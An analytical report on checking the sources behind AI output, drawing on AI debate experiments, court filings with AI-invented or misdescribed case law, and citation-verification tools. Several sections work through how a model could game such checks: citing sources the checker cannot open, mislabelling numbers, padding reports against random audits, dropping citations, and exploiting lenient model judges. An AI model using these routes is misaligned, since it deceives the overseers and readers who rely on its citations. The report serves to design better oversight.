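In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used questions about science-fiction stories around 28,000 characters long. The experts could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software had verified as genuine. For comparison, some judges heard from a single expert, called a consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with language models as the experts.

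| Experts | Judges | Correct with one consultant | Correct with two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | GPT-4-Turbo | 54% | 76% |

Certifying quotations did not stop dishonest consultants from misleading people. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer succeeded 40 per cent of the time. Honest and dishonest consultants both quoted slightly more of the story in each round than debaters did, but judges made more mistakes with consultants than with debaters. In 52 per cent of the roughly 25 wrong decisions, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

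An opponent who has read the story can quote the missing passage or explain what a quotation really refers to. In the tetracycline example, the opponent need only quote the next sentence. But the opponent has to find the evidence first. In 46 per cent of the wrong decisions in human debates, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence. GPT-4 was worse than people at finding useful quotations and often repeated earlier ones, which may be why Michael and colleagues found no benefit from debate between models.

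Quotations can do more good than harm even without their context. Khan and colleagues compared debates in which a model judge saw only quotations, only arguments, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, because a dishonest expert can make up an argument more easily than find genuine text to support it. But the missing context still reduced accuracy. A judge that could read the whole story answered 92.5 per cent of questions correctly, compared with about 76 per cent for one that relied on a debate.

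Later results cast doubt on how much an opponent can correct. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compared full debates with debates that stopped after the opening statements. Judges reached the same verdict on 94 to 99 per cent of questions, so the rebuttals, where an opponent might expose a misleading quotation, seldom changed the outcome. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examined 196 trials in which one debater used an argument designed to exploit a bias and the human judge chose to explain the decision. Judges sided with that debater in 62 per cent of them. Judges who relied on physical evidence tended to be more accurate, but the groups were small.

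### Arguments that nobody can check

An opponent may also know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. In the obfuscated arguments problem, as *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes it, a debater breaks an easy question into hard smaller claims that each look plausible, and the opponent cannot find the faulty one. An honest explanation of a difficult result may look the same, so rejecting every long argument would not help.

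The same problem can affect the evidence an agent provides. Suppose an agent supports a false conclusion with a 200-step analysis in which one step is wrong. A checker who can recognise the mistake but has time to read only 20 randomly chosen steps has a 10 per cent chance of finding it. A checker without the right training might read all 200 and miss it.

In prover-estimator debate, the prover divides the problem into claims, and the estimator only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. The prover must then say which estimate is wrong and in which direction. The estimator therefore no longer has to locate the flaw, though the method has its own limitations.

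### Do requirements push models towards inaccessible evidence?

The strong version of the worry is that a provenance requirement makes models choose evidence because the checker cannot examine it. If a false claim is more likely to pass when it cites a page the checker cannot open than when it cites one the checker can, training that rewards passing favours citing the inaccessible page. This incentive is weaker for true claims, because they would usually pass anyway by citing a supporting page the checker can open.

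Better support checks could therefore make this problem worse. They reduce *p*, so unless the overseer also reduces *u*, inaccessible sources become relatively more attractive for false claims.

The trial of the link-testing tool is the closest test of this, because the models saw the tool's results before they finished. A model could have replaced dead links with pages the tool could not classify. The main results give the unclassified share only with the tool in use, so they don't show whether it rose. But in the larger test without the tool, 6.6 to 17 per cent of the same three models' links went to pages that blocked access, so many of the unclassified links would probably have appeared anyway. The models also proposed fewer links with the tool. GPT-5.1 went from 46 per question to 11, although the test with the tool used only a fifth of the questions.

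Other evidence is less direct. Goyal's model used far fewer DOIs after training, which made its references slower to check, but the papers were still accessible. The human consultants withheld passages that would have exposed them, but the experimenters had assigned them to defend wrong answers. The judges never got to read the story, so there is no comparison with a fully informed judge. Kumar and colleagues varied what the judge could see, but the systems being judged were not choosing sources.

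No published experiment appears to vary a checker's access and measure which sources a model then chooses. Such an experiment could give a model a search tool and questions for which both free and paywalled sources exist. The experimenters would train three copies of the model, each with a different checker. One checker could open every source. The other two could open only free pages, and one would accept sources it couldn't open while the other would reject them. People with full access would then judge every claim and citation. If the strong claim is right, paywalled citations would increase mainly for false claims, and mainly in the copy whose checker accepts sources it can't open.

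The experiment should also include untrained copies that are told in their prompt what the checker can open. They could respond in the opposite way, since a helpful model might choose free pages when told that the reader cannot open the others.

### Treating an unopened source as a failure

An overseer can remove the incentive by rejecting any source the checker cannot open, which makes *u* zero. The system would then have to find another source or leave the claim unsupported. This is a strong reply to the worry about access. Onweller and colleagues already fail paywalled pages in their link test.

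The effect of rejecting unclassified links depends on where the sources come from. If the browser test's results apply to Claude Sonnet 4.5, rejecting every unclassified link would remove about 20 per cent of its links, with dead pages making up about 2 percentage points and real pages about 18. The trade-off looks better for models that cite from memory. Zhao and colleagues checked by hand 35 references that their software could not resolve. They found that 16 were fabricated and four definitely existed, while the other 15 remained unresolved.

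A strict rule that counts links as failures when they can't be checked can also distort a comparison between models. Reddit, which blocks many automated checks, supplied 18 per cent of GPT-5.1's links in the larger test. The researchers opened a sample of these links by hand and then counted the Reddit links as working. Counting them as failures would have raised the model's failure rate from 8.5 to 26.7 per cent. In Naboulsi's experiment, by contrast, counting every unverifiable citation as fabricated did not change the conclusions.

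Most of the pages that could not be accessed belong to academic publishers, so a strict rule may also encourage models to cite weaker sources that are free. A medical answer might cite a news story about a clinical trial instead of the trial itself. An overseer could avoid some of this by sending important paywalled sources to someone with a subscription.

The rule also depends on the checker noticing the barrier. A paywall is easy to notice, and an overseer can refuse a log that is too long to read. But a checker who sees a genuine quotation without its context may not realise that anything is missing. In the story experiments, people judging a single human consultant tended to be overconfident, even though they knew the consultant might be lying.

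## Court filings: invented cases and misdescribed real ones

Courts required lawyers to cite authority long before language models existed. Unlike a peer reviewer, a lawyer has a strong incentive to expose a bad citation in an opponent's brief, and a judge can fine the person who signed the brief. Because every lawyer has to cite authority, court filings can't show what happens without a provenance requirement, but they can show how people respond when someone catches an invented case.

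### A correction that kept the false law

On 22 January 2026, the plaintiffs in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, filed a brief that their side had revised with an AI tool. Five days later, the defendants told the court that the brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted filing it without verifying the citations and submitted a corrected version. The judge, Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026), recounts in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* that the correction removed the quotation marks around false statements of law but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

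One of those cases was *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a 2002 Delaware decision about using corporate funds for personal benefit. The corrected brief still cited it for the idea that fiduciaries (people with a legal duty to act in another's interests) almost always have a financial stake aligned with the organisation they serve, but that idea appears nowhere in the decision.

A text search exposes a fabricated quotation in seconds. Without its quotation marks, the same sentence looks like a paraphrase, and a checker has to read the decision to learn that it deals with something else. The AI tool produced the fabrications, but the plaintiffs' lawyer turned them into misattributions. After an opponent pointed out the problem, the lawyer, in Will's words, "merely deleted quotation marks". The Ecuadorian firms responded similarly to their tax notices.

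The lawyer may not have meant to hide anything. A day after the correction, the lawyer told the court that the cited cases were real and supported the arguments. Someone who had not reread the cases might honestly believe that. The change did not hide the errors, because the defendants were already checking and promptly sent the court a list of the remaining misdescriptions. In July, Will ordered the lawyer to explain why the quotation marks were gone but the false propositions were still there.

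The court ruled on sanctions on 13 November. It fined the lawyer $2,500 for failing to verify the brief and did not penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026). Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026) adds that the lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal.

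Will had met a similar defence a year earlier. In Will (2025), *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock, Inc.*, a man without a lawyer asked the court to order the other side to hand over evidence, and his motion misdescribed real decisions. It quoted one as holding that a party cannot unilaterally stay discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. That decision was about an arrest warrant for contempt, and when Will searched a database of state and federal cases for the quotation, the only result was the motion itself. Another decision, cited for the court's discretion over discovery, did not involve discovery. The man replied that some quotations were "paraphrased rather than verbatim" but that the principles were on point. Will found this untrue and denied the motion for good.

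In both instances, the person who filed the false quotations then claimed only that the cited cases supported the argument. An Oregon federal court dealt with a more extreme version in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, reports that someone deleted fake cases from a filing but left the statements of law in place, and that the court called this a coverup.

*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes another case, in which a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were either missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented. This is the closest of these cases to substitution by a model, but without a list of the errors in the first draft, nobody can tell whether Claude replaced them with different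 errors or left them in.

### What the database of caught errors contains

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public record of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It codes whether the filing fabricated, misquoted or misrepresented legal authority. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, counts 11 US entries in the record from 2023, 37 from 2024, 524 from 2025 and 668 from 2026 up to 27 July.

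The next table shows the share of decisions with each kind of error in four parts of the database. A decision can appear in more than one column, and a few of the errors involve exhibits rather than legal authority.

| Period | Decisions | Fabricated | Falsely quoted | Misrepresented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June and October–December 2023 | 12 | 75% | 17% | 42% |
| January to 20 September 2024 | 33 | 82% | 12% | 42% |
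| 9–23 January 2026 | 50 | 94% | 20% | 34% |
| 19–29 May 2026 | 48 | 88% | 29% | 58% |

Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) ranks the types of error in 719 incidents recorded up to mid-December 2025 but does not give percentages. Fabricated citations were the most common, and misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent. About 90 per cent of the decisions recorded by mid-December came from 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), so the ranking mostly describes that year.

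The share of entries with misrepresentation shows no steady trend. Its rise between January and May 2026 is larger than chance would usually produce in samples of this size, but each sample covers only about two weeks, and courts may have looked harder or described errors more fully. The 2024 figure also depends on how we treat the third of that year's entries that describe errors in words instead of codes. Leaving them out raises it from 42 to 55 per cent, close to the figure for May 2026.

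Invented cases were at least as common in the 2026 samples of caught filings as in the earlier ones. We might expect them to have become less common if sanctions had led people to misdescribe real cases instead. The samples are only weak evidence against a widespread shift of this kind, because many entries may involve people who have just started using AI and never check anything. People without lawyers account for 885 of the 1,492 US entries that Vaquill counted in October. People who have learned to look up each case, but now misdescribe real ones, may not appear in the database.

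### Why caught errors do not give a rate

Nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI, or how many errors in those filings go unnoticed. As UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) puts it, "we are only seeing the instances when someone got caught".

Courts are probably also much better at catching invented cases than misdescribed real ones. In the two 2026 samples, 42 of the 45 decisions that mentioned misrepresentation also mentioned fabrication. Careless use of AI may usually produce both, or an invented case may prompt a judge to read the real ones. An invented case is also a sign that somebody used AI, whereas a misdescribed real case looks like ordinary bad lawyering and may never enter a database about AI. Courts often have to infer AI use, and by Vaquill's count, Charlotin lists the tool as "implied" in 321 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers.

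Even when a filing is in the database, its misrepresentations may not be coded. For one Kansas case from January 2026, Charlotin notes that an automatic reference checker found at least two hallucinations and several misrepresentations, but the entry is coded only for fabrication.

One case allows a rare comparison between a court and an opponent reading the same document. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight places where a company's lawyers had cited authority that did not support the point, came from the wrong jurisdiction or was misquoted. The judge then waited to see how the other side would respond. The opponent flagged one error, a quotation that did not exist. It may have noticed others and thought them not worth raising, but the result is what we would expect if even motivated checkers mostly catch errors that a text search can find.

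These differences make a change in the database hard to interpret. Suppose there are 1,000 filings that cite invented cases and 1,000 whose only fault is misdescribing real ones, and that courts catch 30 per cent of the first group and 3 per cent of the second. The table uses these and other hypothetical numbers to show how three different changes would appear in the database.

| What changes | Caught with inventions | Caught with only misdescriptions | Misdescriptions as a share |
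|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 | 30 | 9% |
| Half the filings with inventions misdescribe real cases instead | 150 | 45 | 23% |
| Lawyers fix half the filings with inventions before filing | 150 | 30 | 17% |
| Courts become three times as good at catching misdescriptions | 300 | 90 | 23% |

The share of misdescribed real cases among the errors courts catch could rise because they are replacing invented cases or because courts are getting better at catching them. The total number of errors caught would differ, but in practice growth in the use of AI would obscure that difference. A flat share is just as ambiguous, because misdescribed cases could be replacing invented ones while courts get worse at catching them, for instance because they have more filings to read.

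To measure the true rate, researchers would have to check citations in a random sample of filings, including those nobody challenged. They would also need to compare the results with filings from before language models, because lawyers misdescribed cases then too.

### Tests of legal research tools

Legal research companies responded to invented cases by giving models access to their databases. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that several of these tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 per cent of queries in a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, although vendors had marketed some of them as free of hallucinations.

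Those figures include false answers as well as misattributed ones, so they are not rates of misattribution. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) describes the study's failures as "incorrect or misgrounded" answers. A misgrounded answer may, for example, give the right deadline for an appeal but cite a case about something else. Magesh and colleagues' range is also now mainly of historical interest, because the models and the products have changed.

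Lawyers have encountered misgrounded answers in practice. In interviews for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender said that the AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis often cite cases that "do not stand for the principles" attributed to them. The example was an answer about whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence, which cited a real case but misdescribed it.

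In a newer test of general chatbots, *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if it led to no case or to a case with a different name. The rate fell from around 25 per cent for early models to 1.23 per cent for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57 per cent for GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, so each document takes longer to check. The test did not check whether real cases supported the claims they were cited for, so it cannot show whether models misattributed claims to real cases more often when they invented fewer cases.

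Liu and colleagues also tested how well AI checkers detect different kinds of error. They altered citations in excerpts from real briefs filed before 2022 and added case summaries written by language models. GPT-5, with access to legal databases, caught 95 per cent of altered quotations and 83 per cent of misrepresented cases. Replacing an invented case with a misdescribed one would therefore lower the chance of detection by GPT-5 by at most 17 percentage points, compared with 85 in the earlier worked example. Weaker models found about half of the misquotations and misrepresentations.

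GPT-5 had a high catch rate, but about six in ten of the passages it flagged were sound. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, was right in 76 per cent of the cases it flagged but found only 63 per cent of the errors overall. The errors researchers plant may also be easier to find than those in real filings.

Even checking that a case exists can be difficult in the United States, because no free database holds every decision. The test included 132 sound citations that were missing from CourtListener, the checkers' main free source. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66 per cent of them as hallucinated, and GPT-5 flagged 25 per cent. People without lawyers face the same obstacle, because they seldom subscribe to commercial databases. In Canada, where a free public database covers all the courts, one tribunal could reasonably expect a litigant to do "a simple search" to confirm that a case exists.

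### What court rules ask lawyers to verify

A rule requiring only that cited cases exist would have allowed the corrected *Leiske* brief to keep citing *Perconti*, a real decision. Several US rules and proposals go further, but they differ in how clearly they cover false descriptions of real cases.

| Rule or proposal | What the signer must stand behind | Would it cover the *Perconti* citation? |
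|---|---|---|
| A rule about existence alone | The case is real | No |
| Florida's court rules, as amended in May 2026 | Authorities exist and are accurately cited | Probably |
| California State Bar proposal | Authorities exist and are accurate | Probably |
| Texas proposal | Citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | Yes, if a holding the court never made counts as fabricated |
| Delaware Chancery Rule 11 | Legal arguments have support in existing law, after a reasonable inquiry | Yes, on Will's reading |

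Florida's wording, as UNC Law Library quotes it, leaves some doubt about whether an accurate citation must also describe the decision correctly. On a narrow reading, only the name, volume and page need to be right, even if the decision doesn't support the claim it is cited for. The amendment's purpose favours the broader reading, but a lawyer in a hurry could comply with the narrow one by running software that checks references against a database. The Texas proposal, which *Commit or Abstain?* describes, avoids much of this doubt by explicitly mentioning holdings, the points of law that a court decided.

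Delaware's rule is older and more general, and it does not mention AI. Will's July letter treated both invented legal propositions and fictitious cases as grounds for inferring a violation. A new rule may therefore add little to lawyers' existing duties to the court. Its practical effect may depend on what it leads them to check before they sign.

None of these wordings covers everything a sound citation requires. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* argues that support also depends on factors such as jurisdiction and date. A brief can describe a decision accurately and still mislead the court if a higher court has since overturned it.

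Penalties for misusing real cases also vary. In November 2025, a New York court publicly censured a lawyer for misrepresenting three cases, though no invented ones were recorded. In May 2026, an Alabama federal court disqualified a lawyer over four false quotations. But UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal involving phantom quotations and misattributed authority, in which the majority responded with a reminder to "exercise care and diligence" and a dissenting judge wanted sanctions. Leniency like this gives people less reason to check for misattribution, as do conference rules that punish only fabricated references.

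*Amending Rule 11 for the Generative AI Era* (2026) proposes removing the "safe harbor" for legal hallucinations, a period in which a party can withdraw or correct a challenged filing without penalty. This would stop people from escaping sanctions with a superficial correction, but it could also discourage them from making a real one. Courts could instead require anyone correcting a brief to supply the passage that supports each disputed statement. In *Leiske*, the lawyer would then have had to look in *Perconti* for the idea about fiduciaries, which does not appear there.

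## Checking support instead of existence

If a lawyer must supply the passage behind each disputed statement, citing a real case is no longer enough to satisfy a court. Researchers have built similar checks for whether sources support AI output. These checks raise the catch rate for misattributions closer to that for fabricated citations, so a shift from fabrication to misattribution does less harm. But every check misses some kinds of errors, and AI errors could shift toward those instead.

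### Tracing a number to the run that produced it

Misattribution accounted for an estimated 81 per cent of the unsupported numbers in the AI-written research papers, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a claim-to-evidence checker that tests whether the label on a stored value fits the sentence reporting it. The program uses no language model and works in three steps:

1. **Match the value.** It searches the agent's result files for entries that round to the reported number. It ignores the agent's code and notes, because a number there doesn't show that an experiment produced it.
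2. **Score the context.** It compares the words around the number in the paper (*C*) with the words in the entry's label and file path (*E*). The score is |*C* ∩ *E*| / √(|*C* ∪ *E*| × |*C*|). If the sentence has nine relevant words, the label has six and they share four, the score is 4/√(11 × 9), or about 0.40. The best match must reach 0.12.
3. **Compare with decoys.** It repeats the scoring with up to ten nearby values, such as 0.4573 and 0.4593 for a reported 0.4583. The reported value must outscore all of them, because otherwise the match could be a coincidence.

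One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The checker found 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits" and certified the number because the match scored 0.38 and no decoy scored as high. Another paper reported an encoder result of 0.1000. The checker did not certify that number because the best match was a training setting, with a score of 0.11. Human annotators agreed with the checker on both numbers.

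The checker certified 85 of 211 human-labelled results, and people could trace 78 of those 85 (92 per cent). Most of this precision came from the context score. The decoys added no precision on the labelled results, but they cut the share of deliberately altered values that the checker would certify from 18.9 to 1.3 per cent. The decoys would matter more if an agent invented its numbers.

The checker certifies only about a third of the numbers that people can trace, so an uncertified number is not necessarily false. An overseer who rejected all 126 labelled results that it left uncertified would remove 46 unsupported numbers, but also 80 that people could trace. The checker missed some traceable numbers because their sentences reported several results at once, which weakened the match, and others because an unrelated log line scored higher.

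### Using a model as the verifier

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the annotators' written guide and the three best-matching entries for each number. Claude recognised 95 per cent of the traceable numbers. It rejected all six numbers that had no supporting entry but accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. All its false acceptances were therefore misattributions, which are the kind of error substitution would produce. The checker accepted seven of these 53 unsupported numbers, compared with Claude's 19.

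The two methods work better together. Among 129 numbers not used to tune the checker, both methods accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable. The model accepted another 50 that the checker had not certified, and 40 of those were traceable. An overseer could accept the numbers that pass both and have a person check the rest.

Models that verify web citations seem to make the opposite mistake, rejecting claims that the sources support. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight models on 624 pairs of claims and links from a report covering 25 subjects. They had altered about 60 per cent of the claims, for example by changing a date or swapping cause and effect. The models rejected about 86 per cent of the subtlest alterations and nearly all the most obvious ones, but they also rejected 18 to 47 per cent of the claims that the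 sources supported. The most expensive model cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, yet the differences in their overall scores on support could be due to chance.

The rejection rates for sound claims are based on only about 115 pairs, because people and models had labelled 18 per cent of the 624 pairs as supported. That is surprisingly few, given that about 40 per cent of the claims were unaltered. Many of the original citations may have been poor, or the labels may have been strict.

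The two studies probably got different results because they used different material. A changed date contradicts the cited page, but a number from the wrong run may appear among entries whose labels differ by one word. A verifier's success at catching planted factual errors is therefore a poor guide to how many misattributed results it will catch.

### Reading the cited paper

Some tools compare a claim with the full text of the paper cited for it. The tool or its user has to obtain the paper, then the tool has to find the relevant passage and judge whether it supports the claim, and any of these steps can go wrong. Examples include the tool built by Mocan and colleagues and those described in *SemanticCite* (Haan, 2025) and *sciwrite-lint* (Samsonau, 2026). A fourth is Skepthical, an AI peer reviewer. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) compared it with 11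 other systems. SemanticCite checks one citation at a time, whereas the other three take a whole manuscript.

| Tool | Measured performance on support | Reported cost or size |
|---|---|---|
| Mocan and colleagues' tool | 71% of verdicts correct, on citations from eight manuscripts | Median of 11 minutes per manuscript |
| SemanticCite | 66% of verdicts correct, on about 112 citations | Runs on a model with 4 billion parameters |
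| sciwrite-lint | No separate figure | About 800 model calls and up to 30 minutes for 50 references, on one consumer graphics card |
| Skepthical | Found 47% of planted citation errors in astrophysics and 53% in machine learning | Uses models from three companies |

The figures are not directly comparable. In Mocan and colleagues' study, one person judged the eight manuscripts, and many of the tool's errors understated the support for a claim, such as calling it "partially supported" when the annotator considered it fully supported. Haan's labels came from GPT-4.1, so the 66 per cent figure measures agreement with another model.

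Samsonau reports that sciwrite-lint caught 98.5 per cent of planted errors, but these were broken cross-references and citation markers with no matching bibliography entry, not unsupported claims. Claude Sonnet reviewed 379 of the tool's findings of all kinds and classed 60 per cent as false alarms and only 14 per cent as genuine. Samsonau has since replaced the title search that caused many of the false alarms.

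Finding the right passage is a large part of the difficulty. Mocan and colleagues' tool ranked the right passage in its top three for 98 per cent of claims when it searched abstracts, but for only 68 per cent when it searched full papers. In a test on 100 biomedical citations, the tool judged up to 73 per cent correctly when given the relevant passages and 64 per cent when it used passages it had found itself.

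An AI checker may also judge a citation without reading the cited paper. Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors such as misquoted values and reversed conclusions in 30 papers. In the astrophysics papers, Skepthical, whose software requires it to retrieve the cited papers, found 46.7 per cent of the citation errors, and no other system found more than 26.7 per cent. Claude Code could download papers from arXiv, but its logs show that it never did. It judged citations by whether they sounded right, as many human reviewers do when deciding which ones to leave unchecked.

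Skepthical had no such advantage in machine learning, where three other systems found 58 to 60 per cent of the errors. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models had learned enough of that literature to recognise many errors without reading the sources. Skepthical's use of several companies' models may also explain part of its lead in astrophysics. Although Skepthical was required to read the sources, it missed about half the planted citation errors.

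Checking tools also make mistakes when they cannot get the full text of a source. Reviewers who tried Mocan and colleagues' tool found that it sometimes retrieved only the free opening pages of a paywalled paper, then returned "Not Supported" instead of warning that it could not read the rest. Haan's tool uses the abstract when it cannot get the full paper. Overseers need to know which verdicts rest on partial text, because a verdict means little if the tool did not read the relevant pages.

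### Quoting the passage

Requiring a quotation makes checking easier, because the system has to find the evidence and a person reads only a few lines. The requirement would also have prevented the superficial correction in *Leiske*.

The drawback is missing context, as in the quotation about milk and doxycycline. Tools that search the full text can have the same problem. Haan's tool splits a paper into pieces of up to 512 characters and shows the model only the three that seem most relevant, or about 250 words in total. If the sentence that limits a finding is in any other piece, the model will not see it. But the checker's software picks the pieces, so the system making a claim can't simply leave out a piece that undercuts it.

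An overseer could combine the two approaches. The system under review would supply a quotation, the software would display the paragraph around it, and a separate search would look for passages that contradict the claim. This would still take much less work than reading the paper, and it would have exposed the problem with the doxycycline quotation.

### Spending a fixed review budget

Suppose a reviewer has 100 minutes for a report with 100 citations. Confirming that a source exists takes one minute, and checking whether it supports the claim takes five. The reviewer can either confirm that every source exists or check support for 20 citations chosen at random.

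As in the earlier worked example, the report's 100 citations include 12 fabrications and 8 misattributions, and an existence check catches 95 per cent of the fabrications and 10 per cent of the misattributions. I also assume that a support check catches 95 per cent of the fabrications and 90 per cent of the misattributions. These numbers are invented, but eight misattributions in 100 citations is not unreasonably high. Samsonau cites a review of 15 studies that found a quotation error rate of 14.5 per cent in medical articles, and most of them were cases where the source did not back the claim.

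| How the reviewer spends the time | Errors caught: 12 fabrications, 8 misattributions | Errors caught: 20 misattributions |
|---|---|---|
| Existence check on all 100 | 12.2 | 2.0 |
| Support check on a random 20 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Software checks existence; reviewer checks support for a random 20 | 13.2 | 3.6 |

Existence checks are far better while fabrications are common, but random support checks catch more once misattributions outnumber fabrications by more than about ten to one. Some research agents have already passed that ratio. In tests by Onweller and colleagues, for example, GPT-5.4's links almost always worked but often didn't support its claims.

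If software can check existence, the reviewer doesn't have to choose between checking existence and checking support. The last row shows the result if the software detects no misattributions and the reviewer samples from the citations it passes. In both columns, this arrangement does at least as well as either check alone.

Checking a random sample of citations leaves most misattributions in the report, so it is mainly useful for testing the report as a whole. If eight of the 100 citations are misattributed, a reviewer who checks the support for 20 has about an 81 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the reviewer then sends the whole report back, the author has a reason to check every citation. Random selection matters because a system, or the person using it, could learn which citations a reviewer usually skips. Guaranteed audits reduced theft from Indonesian road projects, but no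 published experiment appears to test whether random audits reduce misattribution by AI systems.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes an experiment on a different task that could be adapted to citations. A language model is trained with an automatic check that covers only the end of each answer, so a wrong answer with the right ending earns the same reward as a correct one. Only audits of the full answer can distinguish the two. For citations, the routine check could test whether sources exist, and audits of a random sample could test whether the sources support the claims. Varying the audit rate would show how much auditing is needed before misattribution stops being rewarded.

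### Letting a model say it has no source

Each of these checks depends on the model offering a source. A model that has none might do better to say so, but the reward has to favor that. DR Tulu's citation reward, for instance, is higher for an irrelevant source than for no source.

Suppose a model scores 1 point for a citation that passes, loses 3 for one that fails, and gets 0 for admitting it has no source. If the check catches only 10 per cent of bad citations, a bad citation scores an average of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points, so the model does better by always citing something. If the check catches 60 per cent, about the rate at which Claude Opus 5.5 rejected misattributed numbers, a bad citation loses an average of 1.4 points. Citing then scores better than admitting to having no source only when the model's source has more than a 58 per cent chance of being sound, assuming that every sound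 citation passes.

That assumption matters because verifiers often reject good citations. If the check wrongly rejected 30 per cent of them, a rate within the range Leung and colleagues found, even a sound citation would lose the model 0.2 points on average, so it would score best by never citing anything.

In Naboulsi's experiment, the share of answers containing a citation fell from 67.7 per cent with the bare question to 31.9 per cent when the prompt said that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing. But leaving out a citation does not tell the reader that none is available. Naboulsi elsewhere describes the models' abstention rate as near zero, apparently counting only answers that openly declined.

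Stronger models may use the option more often. Naboulsi, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave frontier models hard science problems with prompts that warned against shortcuts and let them decline to answer. The share of problems they declined rose from zero to 27.3 per cent. That test did not involve citations, and the prompts changed more than whether models could decline. The closest test of a provenance requirement is the tool-failure experiment by Sethi and colleagues, in which requiring the model to state whether retrieval had worked nearly eliminated invented values.

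### Where errors could move next

The table lists the error that each check makes cheapest, meaning the easiest way for a false claim to pass.

| Check | Cheapest remaining error | Evidence of a shift towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-to-evidence checker | A real number stored under a false label | Predicted only |
| Model verifier | Whatever that model tends to accept | Observed in training against model judges, but not for citations |
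| Full-text tool | A real paper that the tool cannot obtain | Predicted only |
| Required quotation | Genuine words whose context changes their meaning | Predicted for models; people told to defend wrong answers have misled judges with genuine quotations |
| Random support audit | A few bad citations among many sound ones | Predicted only |
| Permission to have no source | A false claim with no citation | Fewer citations observed; nobody counted the false claims left without one |

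The claim-to-evidence checker relies on labels the agent writes, so an agent rewarded for certified numbers could save the baseline's score under the new method's name. Clear labels evidently help a number pass, because the checker certified 76 per cent of the numbers in the four GPT-6 Astra papers it could process, far above its usual rate. But the agents wrote their papers before Alfaqeeh and colleagues applied the checker, so the study cannot show how agents would respond to it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend inserting numbers into reports directly from the result files, which would prevent most copying errors but not false labels. The checker also skips whole numbers, so it would not flag a paper that reports ten runs when the agent completed nine.

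The only direct evidence that models find the gaps comes from training against a model verifier. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) shows which known weaknesses of a given judge a model exploits when trained against it. Leung and colleagues also cite work by Mahmoud and colleagues in which training against weak judges produced gains that did not carry over to stronger ones. They expect a lenient citation judge to teach models to exploit its leniency and a strict one to make them hedge or cite less, but they did not train any models to test this.

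Full-text tools create an incentive to cite sources they can't read. Samsonau's tool gives a reference a starting reliability score of 0.9 if it can confirm and read the paper, 0.7 if it can only confirm that the paper exists, and 0.3 if it finds no record. A false claim might therefore score better with a real paywalled paper than with a free one whose text shows that the claim is unsupported. Samsonau designed the tool for writing agents to check a draft, fix the problems and check again. That could improve the draft, but an agent could also clear a warning by switching to a source the tool can't open.

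A system could weaken a random audit by padding its report with sound citations. If it added 100 to the report in the worked example, the chance that 20 support checks would catch at least one of the eight misattributions would fall from 81 to about 54 per cent. The overseer can prevent this by checking a fixed share of the citations instead of a fixed number, though longer reports would then take longer to review.

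Letting a model leave a claim unsourced is safe only if the reader treats that claim as unverified. If an overseer treats every answer without a citation as sound, as Naboulsi's scoring did, the model can easily pass by omitting citations. The patient who asked about tetracycline could then again be told, without a source, that milk makes no difference.
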